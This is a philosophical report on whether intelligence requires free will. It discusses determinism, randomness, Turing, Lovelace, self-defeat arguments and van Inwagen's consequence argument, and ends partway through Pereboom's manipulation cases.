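# Does intelligence require free will? Determinism, randomness and agency in minds and machines

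## What intelligence, free will and determinism mean

Whether a mind needs free will to be intelligent depends largely on what those words mean. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people act freely if the laws of nature fix everything they do. In the middle of the twentieth century, the digital computer gave them a new case to consider, a machine whose next step follows from its present state and input, yet which solves problems that people find hard. Some take this as evidence that intelligence and free will are separate things. Others reply that such a machine only appears intelligent. Still others think that a source of real chance, such as a quantum event in a brain or a chip, would make such a system able to choose.

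### Intelligence

Psychologists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence without settling on one. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten of them to find what they share. Walter Bingham defined intelligence as the "ability of an organism to solve new problems", while David Wechsler's definition included acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Nearly all ten describe an individual who tries to succeed at something in an environment and has to cope with situations that nobody could fully foresee. Legg and Hutter summarized this as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This report uses the word in that sense unless an author under discussion requires more.

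This definition covers results and leaves open how an agent gets them. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. But a system that tries a vast number of solutions may eventually find the right one without much intelligence, so they look for agents that adapt and learn quickly.

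They also turned the definition into a formula that gives each agent a single score across many environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes that foundation, but describes the informal definition as one of many that tie intelligence to decision-making performance.

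If intelligence is performance, a machine that performs well is intelligent whether or not its steps were fixed in advance. Other definitions require more than performance. The psychologist James Drever required that the individual be "aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". Lewis Terman required abstract thinking, and V. A. C. Henmon required knowledge. Legg and Hutter object that abstract thinking must then be defined too, and that a library holds plenty of knowledge without being intelligent.

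In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". He thus associated chance with the absence of thought. The British mathematician Alan Turing quoted the lecture in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person.

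### Agency and free will

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that receives signals from an environment and sends signals back in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers usually require a little more. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as one that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be. We can describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it warmer, but the mechanical description is simpler and explains everything the thermostat does, so List thinks we over-interpret if we credit it with choices.

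Agency in this sense may well exist without free will. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom List discusses, argue that artificial systems can count as agents, even moral agents, without free will or mental states.

Free will is harder to define. Timothy O'Connor and Christopher Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), call it "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Neil Levy, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that philosophers typically mean the control people need to deserve blame or praise for what they do. Philosophers disagree about what this control consists of, and two ideas dominate the debate.

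One sense of free will is the ability to do otherwise, which philosophers call having alternative possibilities. Someone choosing between two candidates in a voting booth seems free because either vote is open. The other sense is being the source of one's actions. Michael McKenna and Justin Coates, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), contrast picking up a cup of coffee, which a person does, with the beating of the heart, which merely happens in them.

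List's own account requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control, and it includes a test for control. Suppose a committee member raises an arm to vote yes. The intention controls the movement if the arm would have stayed down without that intention and would have gone up again with the same intention in similar circumstances. A sleepwalker's movements don't depend on such an intention.

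### Determinism and the positions on it

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer explains determinism as the idea that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterward. This differs from fatalism, the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, people's actions still affect what happens, but the past and the laws fix those actions too.

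Indeterminism is the denial of determinism, and it can be true for trivial reasons. Hoefer imagines a world that runs on deterministic laws except that a particle pops into existence about once every thousand years in any very large region of space. Determinism is false in that world, but the particles are no reason to worry less about free will.

People also call a machine deterministic, meaning only that its current state and input determine its next state. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. The positions of the wheel and the lever determine the wheel's next position. Turing put digital computers in the same class, though they have far more states. The machine then running at Manchester had about 10<sup>50,000</sup>. Such a machine can behave deterministically even if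 the universe does not, provided its parts are reliable enough that microscopic chance events don't affect its states.

Four positions on free will recur throughout the literature:

- **Compatibilism** is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held an early version: an action is up to you when it comes about through you, by way of your own choices, whatever caused those choices.
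- **Incompatibilism** is the view that determinism rules free will out.
- **Libertarianism**, which has nothing to do with the political movement, adds to incompatibilism the claim that we do have free will, so that determinism must be false. Many scholars count Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, as its first clear defender.
- **Free-will scepticism** is the view that nobody has free will of the kind that would make people deserve blame or praise.

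Epicurus held a view close to libertarianism. He thought atoms occasionally swerve slightly from their usual paths. Many readers think he meant the swerve to explain human freedom, though scholars dispute this and nobody knows how the explanation would have worked. The swerve is a precursor of the modern proposals about quantum events.

### Determined, predictable, random, pseudo-random

Determinism concerns what the laws of nature fix, while predictability concerns what somebody can work out. For predictors with limited powers, Hoefer finds no logical connection between the two. People arguing about machines and freedom often confuse them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged this confusion by imagining an intellect that knew every force and position at one instant and could therefore work out the whole future.

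A process can be deterministic and still be unpredictable in practice. Suppose a ball is moving on a frictionless billiard table that has a round obstacle on it. Newton's laws fix the ball's path completely, but each time it hits the obstacle, any small difference in its direction grows. After several such collisions, two shots that began almost identically follow very different paths, so a predictor who measures the starting direction with even a slight error soon cannot tell where the ball will be. A record of which quarter of the table the ball occupies every thirty seconds will look random, although a much finer record, taken ten times a second, would reveal the orderly motion.

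The opposite case is a process that is random yet predictable on average. Antony Eagle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, gives the example of measuring a particle's spin, a quantum property, along one axis when the particle has a definite spin only along another. The two possible results are equally likely, and in standard quantum mechanics nothing about the particle beforehand determines which will occur, although Bohmian quantum theories are deterministic. No one can predict any single result, but in 10,000 such measurements the count of either result will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time.

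Tossed coins, the usual symbol of chance, are a poorer example of it. Hoefer cites experiments by Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery in which coins behaved identically when the starting conditions were exactly the same.

"Random" also has more than one meaning. It can describe a process or its product. Eagle ties chance to the process: a coin placed heads up and a coin that lands heads after a toss end in the same position, but only the toss involves chance. Mathematicians often use "random" to describe the product. As the philosopher Thomas Icard explains, they count an object as random to the extent that it has no short description, so a chance process may well produce something that is not random, such as ten heads in a row. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) proposes another definition, which is stated in its title. Here "random" describes the process, and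 a random step is one that nothing beforehand determines.

Pseudo-random numbers look random but come from a fixed rule. For example, a rule might multiply a number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Applying it to 7 gives 6, applying it to 6 gives 1, and continuing gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. The starting number, here 7, is called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the rule can work out the whole sequence. The pattern in this example is easy to spot because odd and even numbers alternate. Generators in actual use have better rules and far larger numbers, and their output passes statistical tests for randomness. That output is still determined, and anyone who has the seed can predict it, though in practice nobody else can.

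### Turing's dice, digits and radium

In his 1950 paper, Turing described a variant of the digital computer "with a random element", which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the result. People sometimes said such a machine had free will, he wrote, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He also noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine can produce a similar effect by consulting the digits of π, which are fixed by definition.

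Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer to show how hard it can be to predict a deterministic machine from its replies. Given any sixteen-digit number, the program answered with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these answers to predict its reply to a number they had not yet tried.

Turing did see a use for chance in searching, which had nothing to do with freedom. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until one fits. Random picking needs no record of what one has already tried, and it avoids the risk that a systematic search will begin with a long stretch containing no solutions. The example illustrates this poorly, because only 81 fits, and counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random picking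 would need about 150 on average. Turing's argument was about problems with many solutions. He thought learning was one of them, a search for any of the many forms of behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, so he judged it "probably wise" to give a learning machine a random element.

Turing returned to free will in May 1951, in a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* He told listeners that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a programmed computer is "completely determined". He suggested that our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might really have free will but nothing in our behaviour reveals it, in which case even a perfect imitation of a person would be a sham. He did not know how to decide between these possibilities. He did not include the compatibilist answer, that a determined being could have free will.

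Either way, Turing went on, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. He suggested that a builder could let a roulette wheel or the radioactive decay of radium, a standard example of chance, settle some of the machine's choices. But he thought even this was unnecessary, because it is easy to build a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it was built. He added that neither method would solve the main problem, how to program a machine to think.

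### Three copies of one program

A program that plans a delivery van's route can illustrate Turing's alternatives. Each morning it reads the traffic reports, rates three routes by how likely each is to be the quickest, and picks one. On some mornings the ratings are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Three copies of the program could have the same goal, information and ratings on such a morning, and differ only in how they use the ratings to choose a route.

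| Copy | How it picks | Choices over 1,000 such mornings | If someone reruns it from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always takes the top-rated route | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | Same choices |
| Pseudo-random | Draws according to the ratings, using a generator with a seed | About 600 / 300 / 100 | Same choices, in the same order |
| Quantum | Draws according to the ratings, using measurements of particle spin | About 600 / 300 / 100 | Similar totals, in a different order |

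The greedy and pseudo-random copies are both determined but behave differently, so comparing them shows the value of varied behaviour. The pseudo-random and quantum copies behave so alike that someone watching the van could not tell which was planning its route. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, at least, they differ in whether the future was open when the program made its pick. If openness by itself makes a system more of an agent, the quantum copy must be more of an agent than the pseudo-random one.

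The example raises four questions:

1. Can a determined system, such as the greedy copy or the pseudo-random one, be intelligent?
2. If it is intelligent, does it have free will as well?
3. Does chance make a system better at solving problems?
4. Does chance make it more of an agent, with more control over what it does?

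## Arguments that thinking requires free will

The greedy program that plans a van's route can only take the road it rates highest. Many philosophers have held that nothing so constrained could think, and that people could not think either if the past and the laws of nature fixed every step of their thoughts. The oldest argument for this view is about people, and is meant to show that determinists contradict themselves.

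### The self-defeat argument

Epicurus, writing around 300 BC, held that people who say everything happens by necessity cannot fault those who deny it, since by their own account the denial also happens by necessity. This argument survives as a single sentence, but the historian of philosophy David Sedley, in *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism*, reconstructs a longer version from three charred Herculaneum copies of Epicurus's *On Nature*. In it, the determinist argues with an opponent as though the opponent were responsible for talking nonsense. The determinist can reply that he too argues by necessity, and say the same about that reply, and so on forever, but he keeps crediting himself with reasoning well and blaming his opponent for reasoning badly. Epicurus adds that a determinist who calls our conduct "necessary" but otherwise leaves it as it was has only changed a word.

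Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason must regard itself as the author of its own principles. People who thought an outside impulse had determined their judgement would attribute the judgement to that impulse rather than to their reason. Kant concluded that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. He did not think this was a theoretical proof that anyone is free.

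Twentieth-century writers again used this point to attack determinism. Karl Popper argued in 1972 that if physical determinism is true, nobody can argue for it, because "purely physical conditions" cause every belief and people who think that good arguments persuaded them are deceiving themselves. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas wrote in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970) that if determinism were true, we would have to treat the determinist's arguments as conditioned reflexes. More recently, Robert Lockie defended the argument at book length in *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018). He gives a shorter version in *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, arguing that if determinism were true, we would lack the control we need to think as we ought, and would not be justified in believing anything, including the case against freedom.

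In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix every belief, including the belief in determinism.
2. If the past and the laws fix a belief, the person does not hold it for reasons.
3. Nobody is justified in holding a belief that they do not hold for reasons.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing it.

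Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be weaker than most of the argument's defenders want. Stephen Kearns, in *Free Will and Epistemology*, a review of Lockie's book, points out that determinism could be true even if nobody is justified in believing it. Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette, in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *Free Will and Epistemology* (2019), an issue about the same book, illustrates the difference between a false belief and an unjustified one with an imaginary student called Tommy. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, he is wrong, because he has that one. If he believes that he will not form a single justified belief today, he may well be right, but then he is not justified in thinking so. At best, the self-defeat argument shows that belief in determinism is unjustified, like Tommy's second belief, and leaves open whether determinism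 is true.

The first premise only spells out what determinism means, and few people would quarrel with the third. The dispute is about the second.

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, thought this argument confused causing with forcing. In a reply quoted in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, 1972), he said that true and false beliefs both have causes, but a well-founded belief is caused by the person's awareness of the evidence. Even if determinism is true, someone who sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained would have concluded something else if the streets had been dry. Grünbaum added that a belief without definite causes would be arbitrary, since we would have no more reason to accept it than any other.

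Patricia Churchland gave a similar answer in "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?" (1981) to the neuroscientist John Eccles, who had argued that a determined brain would respond automatically, as its genes and conditioning had shaped it, and so could not reason. In a passage that Joseph Wayne Smith quotes in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, Churchland replied that determinism implies that our reasoning has causes, not that we don't reason. She compared Eccles to a vitalist, someone who believes that living things depend on a special vital spirit. A vitalist could "refute" an opponent by observing that only the living can argue, so the opponent must have a vital spirit. This refutation works only for someone who already accepts vitalism.

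Smith thinks Churchland caricatured her opponents by writing as if they had to say that free actions have no causes. In his view, they can accept that an action has many causes and deny only that those causes guaranteed it. But he agrees with her that the self-defeat argument assumes what it should prove.

Popper assumes that if determinism is true, physical events cause our beliefs *instead of* reasons. Chevarie-Cossette grants that nobody would believe anything rationally if that were so. But a determinist can reject the "instead of", because the events in the brain may be how the evidence produces the belief. Philosophers disagree about how a reason can make a difference if physical events already account for everything the body does, but that puzzle is no easier for someone who thinks the physical events in the brain are partly random.

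In Lockie's version of the argument, if determinism is true, the Big Bang and the laws of nature entirely determined that some people would be determinists, before any evidence or argument existed. Kearns answers that "entirely" can mean either that the Big Bang was enough to bring the belief about or that nothing later also brought it about, and the first does not imply the second. The later causes could include reading a good argument.

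### Does a calculator follow reasons?

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer used the example of a calculating machine to argue that causes and reasons are compatible. Physical causes drive the machine, and its results obey the laws of arithmetic. James Jordan, who defended the self-defeat argument in 1969, replied that engineers build calculators to meet the standards of arithmetic. He argued that if determinism is true, people have no such guarantee of correctness, so their beliefs would be right only by luck and they could not recognize their mistakes.

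Boyle and colleagues do not accept this, although they too reject determinism. A determinist can explain how people became good at finding out the truth, for example by its value for survival. Animals that often mistook predators for bushes would have left few descendants. This explains reliable eyesight better than reliable metaphysics, but the same doubt about metaphysics would apply to a creature with an undetermined will.

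The question remains whether a calculator follows reasons or only happens to agree with them. Three devices might each answer "4" when someone enters 2 + 2: a working calculator, a device whose jammed display always shows 4, and a device that shows the roll of a die. All three agree with arithmetic this time, but only the working calculator's answer depends on the question. Its agreement with arithmetic is therefore no coincidence, and its answers are dependable because the machine is deterministic.

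A machine whose behaviour is fully determined can detect its own errors. If someone uses a simple calculator that keeps only ten digits to divide 1 by 3 and then multiply the result by 3, it shows 0.9999999999. A person can see that this is wrong, because they know that the second step should undo the first. The calculator has nothing in it that represents what the answer should be. But if it is given a program that does the same sum in exact fractions, compares the results and reports any difference, the enlarged machine detects the error and is as determined as before. There is still a serious doubt about whether it *understands* arithmetic, but adding a source of chance to the machine would not remove that doubt.

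### Duties to think well

Lockie's main argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If determinism is true, nobody can reason differently from how they do, so it is never true that someone ought to have reasoned differently. Lockie infers that there is then no way anyone ought to reason. On his view, people are justified in a belief only if they have done their duty to think responsibly, so determinism would mean that nobody is justified in any belief. This argument does not need the claim that causes exclude reasons.

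Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu, also writing in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, grant almost all of this for the sake of argument but argue that a step is missing. A determinist *can* believe in determinism, because she does, so "ought implies can" is compatible with her having a duty to believe it. The principle only rules out a duty to believe the opposite, which she never thought she had. Lockie's conclusion requires a further principle, that nobody ought to do something unless they are also able *not* to do it. That is much harder to accept, because most people cannot bring themselves to deny that 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody thinks this makes their belief any worse.

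Chevarie-Cossette's version is less direct but harder to dismiss. If "ought" implies "can" and nobody can ever do otherwise, our only duties would be to do exactly what we actually do. That is absurd, so we have no duties. With no duties to fail in, nobody is irrational. And if nothing could count as irrational, it makes little sense to call anything rational. He concludes that those who deny that we can ever do otherwise must give up either that denial or the principle. Compatibilists can avoid this choice more easily, since many of them think a determined person is able to do otherwise in the ordinary sense of "able".

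Another reply, which Chevarie-Cossette considers and rejects, is that some standards apply to people whether or not they can meet them. A dean who misses a meeting because of a car accident has still not done what his job requires. A man in a tinfoil hat who cannot stop believing contradictions is still irrational. Chevarie-Cossette objects that professional rules and etiquette are trivial, whereas true belief matters for its own sake. Perhaps it does, but health matters a great deal even to people who have no power to achieve it. A calculator that shows 0.9999999999 instead of 1 has made a mistake, though it had no duty and no alternative. Luca Zanetti's *Determinism and Judgment* likewise argues that Lockie's argument depends on the idea that justification is a matter of doing one's duty. Without that idea, the argument gives no reason to think that people reason badly if their reasoning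 is determined.

### Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen's argument from simplicity

Boyle and colleagues thought that all earlier self-defeat arguments begged the question, and they offered one of their own. It starts from the fact that people often feel a choice is really up to them. A determinist says this feeling is misleading and recommends that account because it is simpler. But a rule of simplicity is a norm about what people ought to do if they want to explain things, and it depends on the more general norm that people ought to take the means their ends require.

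People can follow such a norm or ignore it, so something has to account for which they do. Boyle and colleagues argue that it cannot be a prior cause. If it were, the determinist and the opponent would each just be caused to say that everyone "ought" to agree with them, and the determinist could not rule out the opponent's view. That leaves free choice, so they conclude that someone must be *able* to choose freely, though they do not claim that anyone has ever done so.

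The weak step is the claim that a cause would take away the norm's force. When rounding causes a calculator to give a wrong answer, the answer is still wrong, and there seems to be no reason to treat a person's failure to prefer the simpler theory differently. Smith, replying to a later book by the same three authors, adds that determinists reject free choice because they think it does not exist or that the arguments for it are too weak, and need not say that believing in it breaks a rule.

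Their definition of determinism is unusually broad. It covers any view on which human action needs no special kind of explanation, even if nature contains chance. So if their argument worked, appealing to quantum events in the brain would not avoid its conclusion. They make a similar point about Lucas. His fuller case, like the physicist Roger Penrose's later one, rests on Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. At most, they say, his case would show that physics cannot explain human thinking, not that people choose freely.

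### Searle's gap and the feeling of open options

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), the American philosopher John Searle argued from the experience of deciding. A person's reasons for an action do not normally feel as if they make the action happen, and Searle called this "the gap". It appears between weighing reasons and deciding, between deciding and starting to act, and throughout a long action such as learning a language, which takes continued effort. He thought that people whose beliefs and desires really do compel them, such as an addict in the grip of a craving, are not acting rationally in the ordinary way. For Searle, rationality only makes sense where irrationality is possible, and that requires the gap.

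Searle accepted that the gap might be an illusion and that brain processes might determine every decision. He disliked the idea because conscious deliberation, which takes a great deal of time and energy, would then seem to make no difference to what we do. That inference is mistaken, because a determined process can still affect the outcome. The greedy route planner is determined, but its choice of route depends on how it rates the options. If a programmer deleted the rating step, the van would go another way.

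Perhaps people cannot deliberate without assuming that their options are open. Searle imagined a diner who tells the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait to see what he orders. Searle said that the diner would still be choosing to do that. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that people can deliberate about whether to do something only if they believe both that they can do it and that they can refrain. He imagined someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. This person can wonder which door to try, but cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen inferred that determinists who deliberate, as they all do, contradict themselves.

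Tomis Kapitan replied in 1986 that deliberators need only see their options as open relative to what they know. Someone choosing between the fish and the soup can think that the past has already fixed what they will order, as long as they don't yet know what that is and nothing they believe rules out either dish. Boyle and colleagues, who opposed determinism, had described the experience of choice in similar terms. They wrote that people stop seeing the other options as possible once they are *aware* of something that is enough to settle the matter.

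Derk Pereboom added a second condition to deal with van Inwagen's two-door example: deliberators must believe that they will act on whatever they decide is best. The person in the room fails this condition because they know that choosing the left-hand door might not get them through it. So the example shows only that deliberators must expect their decisions to take effect, not that they must believe the future is open. Dana Nelkin also argued that rational deliberators don't need to believe their options are undetermined. They need only a belief about how their deliberation will explain what they do.

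The claim that deliberation needs open options is partly about what deliberators believe. Even if van Inwagen were right that they must believe their options are open, that belief could be false. Anthony Kenny, in *Determinism and Mind*, recalls a very old example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that the door has been locked the whole time. He may have thought hard about whether to leave.

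### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered several versions of the remark in his 1950 paper. If it means that machines never do anything really new, he asked, who can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known principles? If it means that machines cannot surprise us, it is false, he said, because they often surprised him. A critic might reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, but the same would be true when a book or another person surprised him. He thought the objection was appealing because people mistakenly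 assume that someone who knows a set of facts immediately knows everything that follows from them.

The proof of the four-colour theorem is a good illustration. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 two mathematicians at the University of Illinois had a computer check 1,936 cases, which took about 1,200 hours. They knew how to order the machine to do this, but not how the checks would come out. But they had planned the proof themselves, so in that respect Lovelace's description still fits.

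In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test based on Ada Lovelace's objection. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces something, such as a story, that its designers cannot explain from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions. The machine must also be able to repeat the process that produced the output, which rules out hardware faults. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written Brutus, a program that composed short stories about betrayal, but it fails the test because they can explain how it produces them.

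Whether any determined program could pass the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the program's steps is enough, then no such program can pass, however good its stories are, and failing shows only that the program is determined. If the designers need an explanation they can follow, then a program could pass because it is too large for anyone to understand, and passing would reflect the limits of the designers' understanding. By the same standard, a poet would no longer count as original once neuroscientists could explain how the poems were produced.

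### Performance and the meaning of a word

Some later writers share Lovelace's verdict and base it on free will. The post *On Artificial Intelligence & Free Will*, for example, compares a machine to a puppet that thinks of a clever way to move its arms but can only move them as the strings pull. The puppet is meant to show that intelligence is useless without free will. But the puppet is intelligent, since it thought of the clever way. Its problem is that its plan has no effect on its arms, whereas a determined robot's plan may be what moves its arms.

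The claim that a determined machine cannot be intelligent may mean that it cannot do something intelligent beings can do. Someone could refute that by building a determined machine that does it. The claim may instead mean that we should not call a determined machine intelligent whatever it does. This is a proposal about how to use a word, so no machine's achievement could refute it.

In *Free will and algorithms*, Cristiano Calì asks a question of the first kind. A chess champion can play a bad move on purpose so that a talented young opponent wins. Could Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, do that? Deep Blue's only goal was to win, but programmers could give a machine the additional goal of encouraging beginners, and it would then sometimes lose on purpose. More fundamentally, Calì argues that engineers cannot reproduce freedom because nobody knows what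 it is. If so, nobody can be sure that a machine lacks it either.

In his 2016 column *What Is Intelligence?*, the Israeli rabbi and writer Michael Abraham defines intelligence as the ability to decide freely in the right direction when solving complex problems. In his view, people who decide correctly more often are more intelligent, but without free judgement there is no intelligence at all. He therefore credits a computer's successes to its programmer's intelligence, and a bird's to the intelligence of whoever made the laws of nature.

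Abraham defends this definition with the example of flowing water. Physicists cannot solve the equations for it in most cases, he says, yet water "solves" them whenever it flows. If intelligence were just the ability to solve hard problems, water would be highly intelligent. But water cannot get the answer wrong, because the equations describe whatever it does. It has no goal that it could fail to reach, whereas a chess program has one and sometimes loses. Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about achieving goals in many environments, therefore already excludes water without mentioning freedom. It also excludes another of Abraham's examples, a sleeping man whose hand happens to write out the equations that Einstein was looking for, because he would not be able to solve the next problem.

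It is also hard to tell who meets Abraham's condition. When a reader asked why Einstein's genius should count if a great footballer's might not, Abraham answered that a footballer acts too quickly for judgement, while Einstein thought before reaching his theories. But taking time to think isn't evidence of an open future, since a deterministic chess program can spend minutes on a move. Abraham admitted that he was assuming Einstein had free judgement, as he would with anyone else.

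He then argues from this definition that the world is not deterministic, because people find the word "intelligence" meaningful and it would have no meaning in a deterministic world. The same reasoning would prove that the Earth stands still, if we defined a sunrise as the Sun climbing over a motionless Earth and pointed out that sunrises happen. When people learned that the Earth turns, they kept the word and changed the definition. One of Abraham's readers, apparently an AI researcher, agreed that the definition of intelligence is incompatible with determinism, and likewise gave up the definition.

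Kearns raises a difficulty for the view that determined beings cannot think. A deterministic universe might contain an almost exact duplicate of a person, one that talks, plans and solves problems as that person does. If nothing in determinism rules this out, those who deny that the duplicate thinks cannot point to anything it fails to do. They would have to say that it lacks something that does not show in behaviour. They would also have to say whether people could treat it however they liked because it was not really a thinker.

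Kenny had a different reason for denying that the computers of his day used language. He said they lacked long-term goals of their own, and that only agents who have such goals and share a way of life can give symbols a meaning. He did not think that being deterministic disqualified them. The biologist C. H. Waddington objected that slaves use language even though they do not choose their goals. Kenny answered that speakers need not choose every goal, but must be able to choose long-term ones.

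## Arguments over whether a determined agent can be free

Like Kenny, most philosophers who write about free will accept that a determined system could be intelligent enough to plan, learn and solve problems. They disagree about whether it could also be free. An incompatibilist can admire Deep Blue's chess while denying that the machine was ever free to make a different move. A compatibilist can reply that people may be just as determined as Deep Blue and still have free will, because freedom depends on how a choice comes about.

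### The consequence argument

The best-known argument for incompatibilism comes from van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will*. Gustafsson (2017) gives a short version in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything anyone does. Nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws, so if determinism is true, nobody has any say over what they do.

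Van Inwagen also worked out a stricter version, which makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. He wrote N*p* to mean that *p* is true and that nobody has ever had any choice about whether it is. He used two rules:

- **Alpha:** if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*. For example, nobody has a choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4.
- **Beta:** if N*p*, and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether a storm hits the coast, or about whether the harbour floods if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether the harbour floods.

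Let P<sub>0</sub> describe the complete state of the world at some moment before there were any people. Let L state all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth about what somebody does, such as "Ann votes yes". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if P<sub>0</sub> and L, then P. (This is what determinism implies.)
2. Necessarily, if P<sub>0</sub>, then (if L then P). (The same claim, rearranged.)
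3. N(if P<sub>0</sub>, then (if L then P)). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. N P<sub>0</sub>. (Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L then P). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N L. (Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. N P. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

According to Uzquiano's *The Consequence Argument*, a determined agent's powerlessness over the past and the laws of nature transfers to its acts. The argument isn't specific to people. If a van takes the ring road, the same steps show that the greedy route planner had no choice about its route, and that its programmers had no choice about how they wrote it.

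*How to Make Beta Better* discusses the counterexample to Beta that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996, which led van Inwagen to revise his argument. Suppose a coin has stayed in a drawer all day, though somebody could have tossed it. Nobody had a choice about whether it failed to land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody had a choice about whether it failed to land at all. But somebody did have that choice, because they could have tossed it.

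Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. Roughly, N*p* now means that nobody could have done anything that *might* have made *p* false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. But the premises about the past and the laws now claim more, so they are easier to dispute. Gustafsson shows that the argument needs the stronger claim for only one of the two premises, and it can be either one.

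David Lewis had already attacked the premise about the laws in 1981. He thought that even if determinism is true and he has just left his hand resting on the desk, he could have raised it. He admitted that if he had, some actual law would have been broken, probably by a tiny event in his brain shortly beforehand, but he denied that this gave him any extraordinary power. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could break a law by their own act, whereas Lewis claimed only that he could do something ordinary that would not have happened unless a law had already been broken. Van Inwagen replied that this is still incredible, because it means free agents could do things that require a miracle.

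I think the real dispute is about what "able" means. A parked car can do 150 kilometres an hour, even though its present state and the laws of nature imply that it will still be parked a second from now. When people say what the car can do, they don't hold every detail of its present state fixed. Compatibilists think "Ann could have voted no" should be understood in the same way. Incompatibilists reply that a car's top speed is only a general capacity, and that freedom requires Ann to have been able to vote no at that moment, with everything as it was.

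Compatibilists have had trouble saying exactly what the looser sense of "able" is. An older proposal was that Ann was able to vote no if she would have voted no had she chosen to. In 1968 Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample in which someone offers him a bowl of red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but they remind him of drops of blood and he cannot bring himself to choose one. The old definition implies that he is able to take a sweet, which seems wrong.

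### Manipulated people and designed machines

Other incompatibilists argue from cases in which someone else arranges what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the general pattern. Suppose someone manipulates a man into an act, but the man still meets every condition compatibilists have proposed for freedom. These incompatibilists claim that he is not free or responsible, and that an ordinary determined agent is no different in any way that matters. They conclude that the ordinary agent is not free or responsible either.

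Derk Pereboom's 2001 version has four cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman called White because he thinks he will gain by it.

1. Neuroscientists operate on Plum's brain by a radio-like device while he deliberates, and make his reasoning strongly selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he often, though not always, reasons selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him, rigorously and when he was too young to resist, to reason in the same way.
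4. Plum grew up as people usually do, but in a world where determinism is true.

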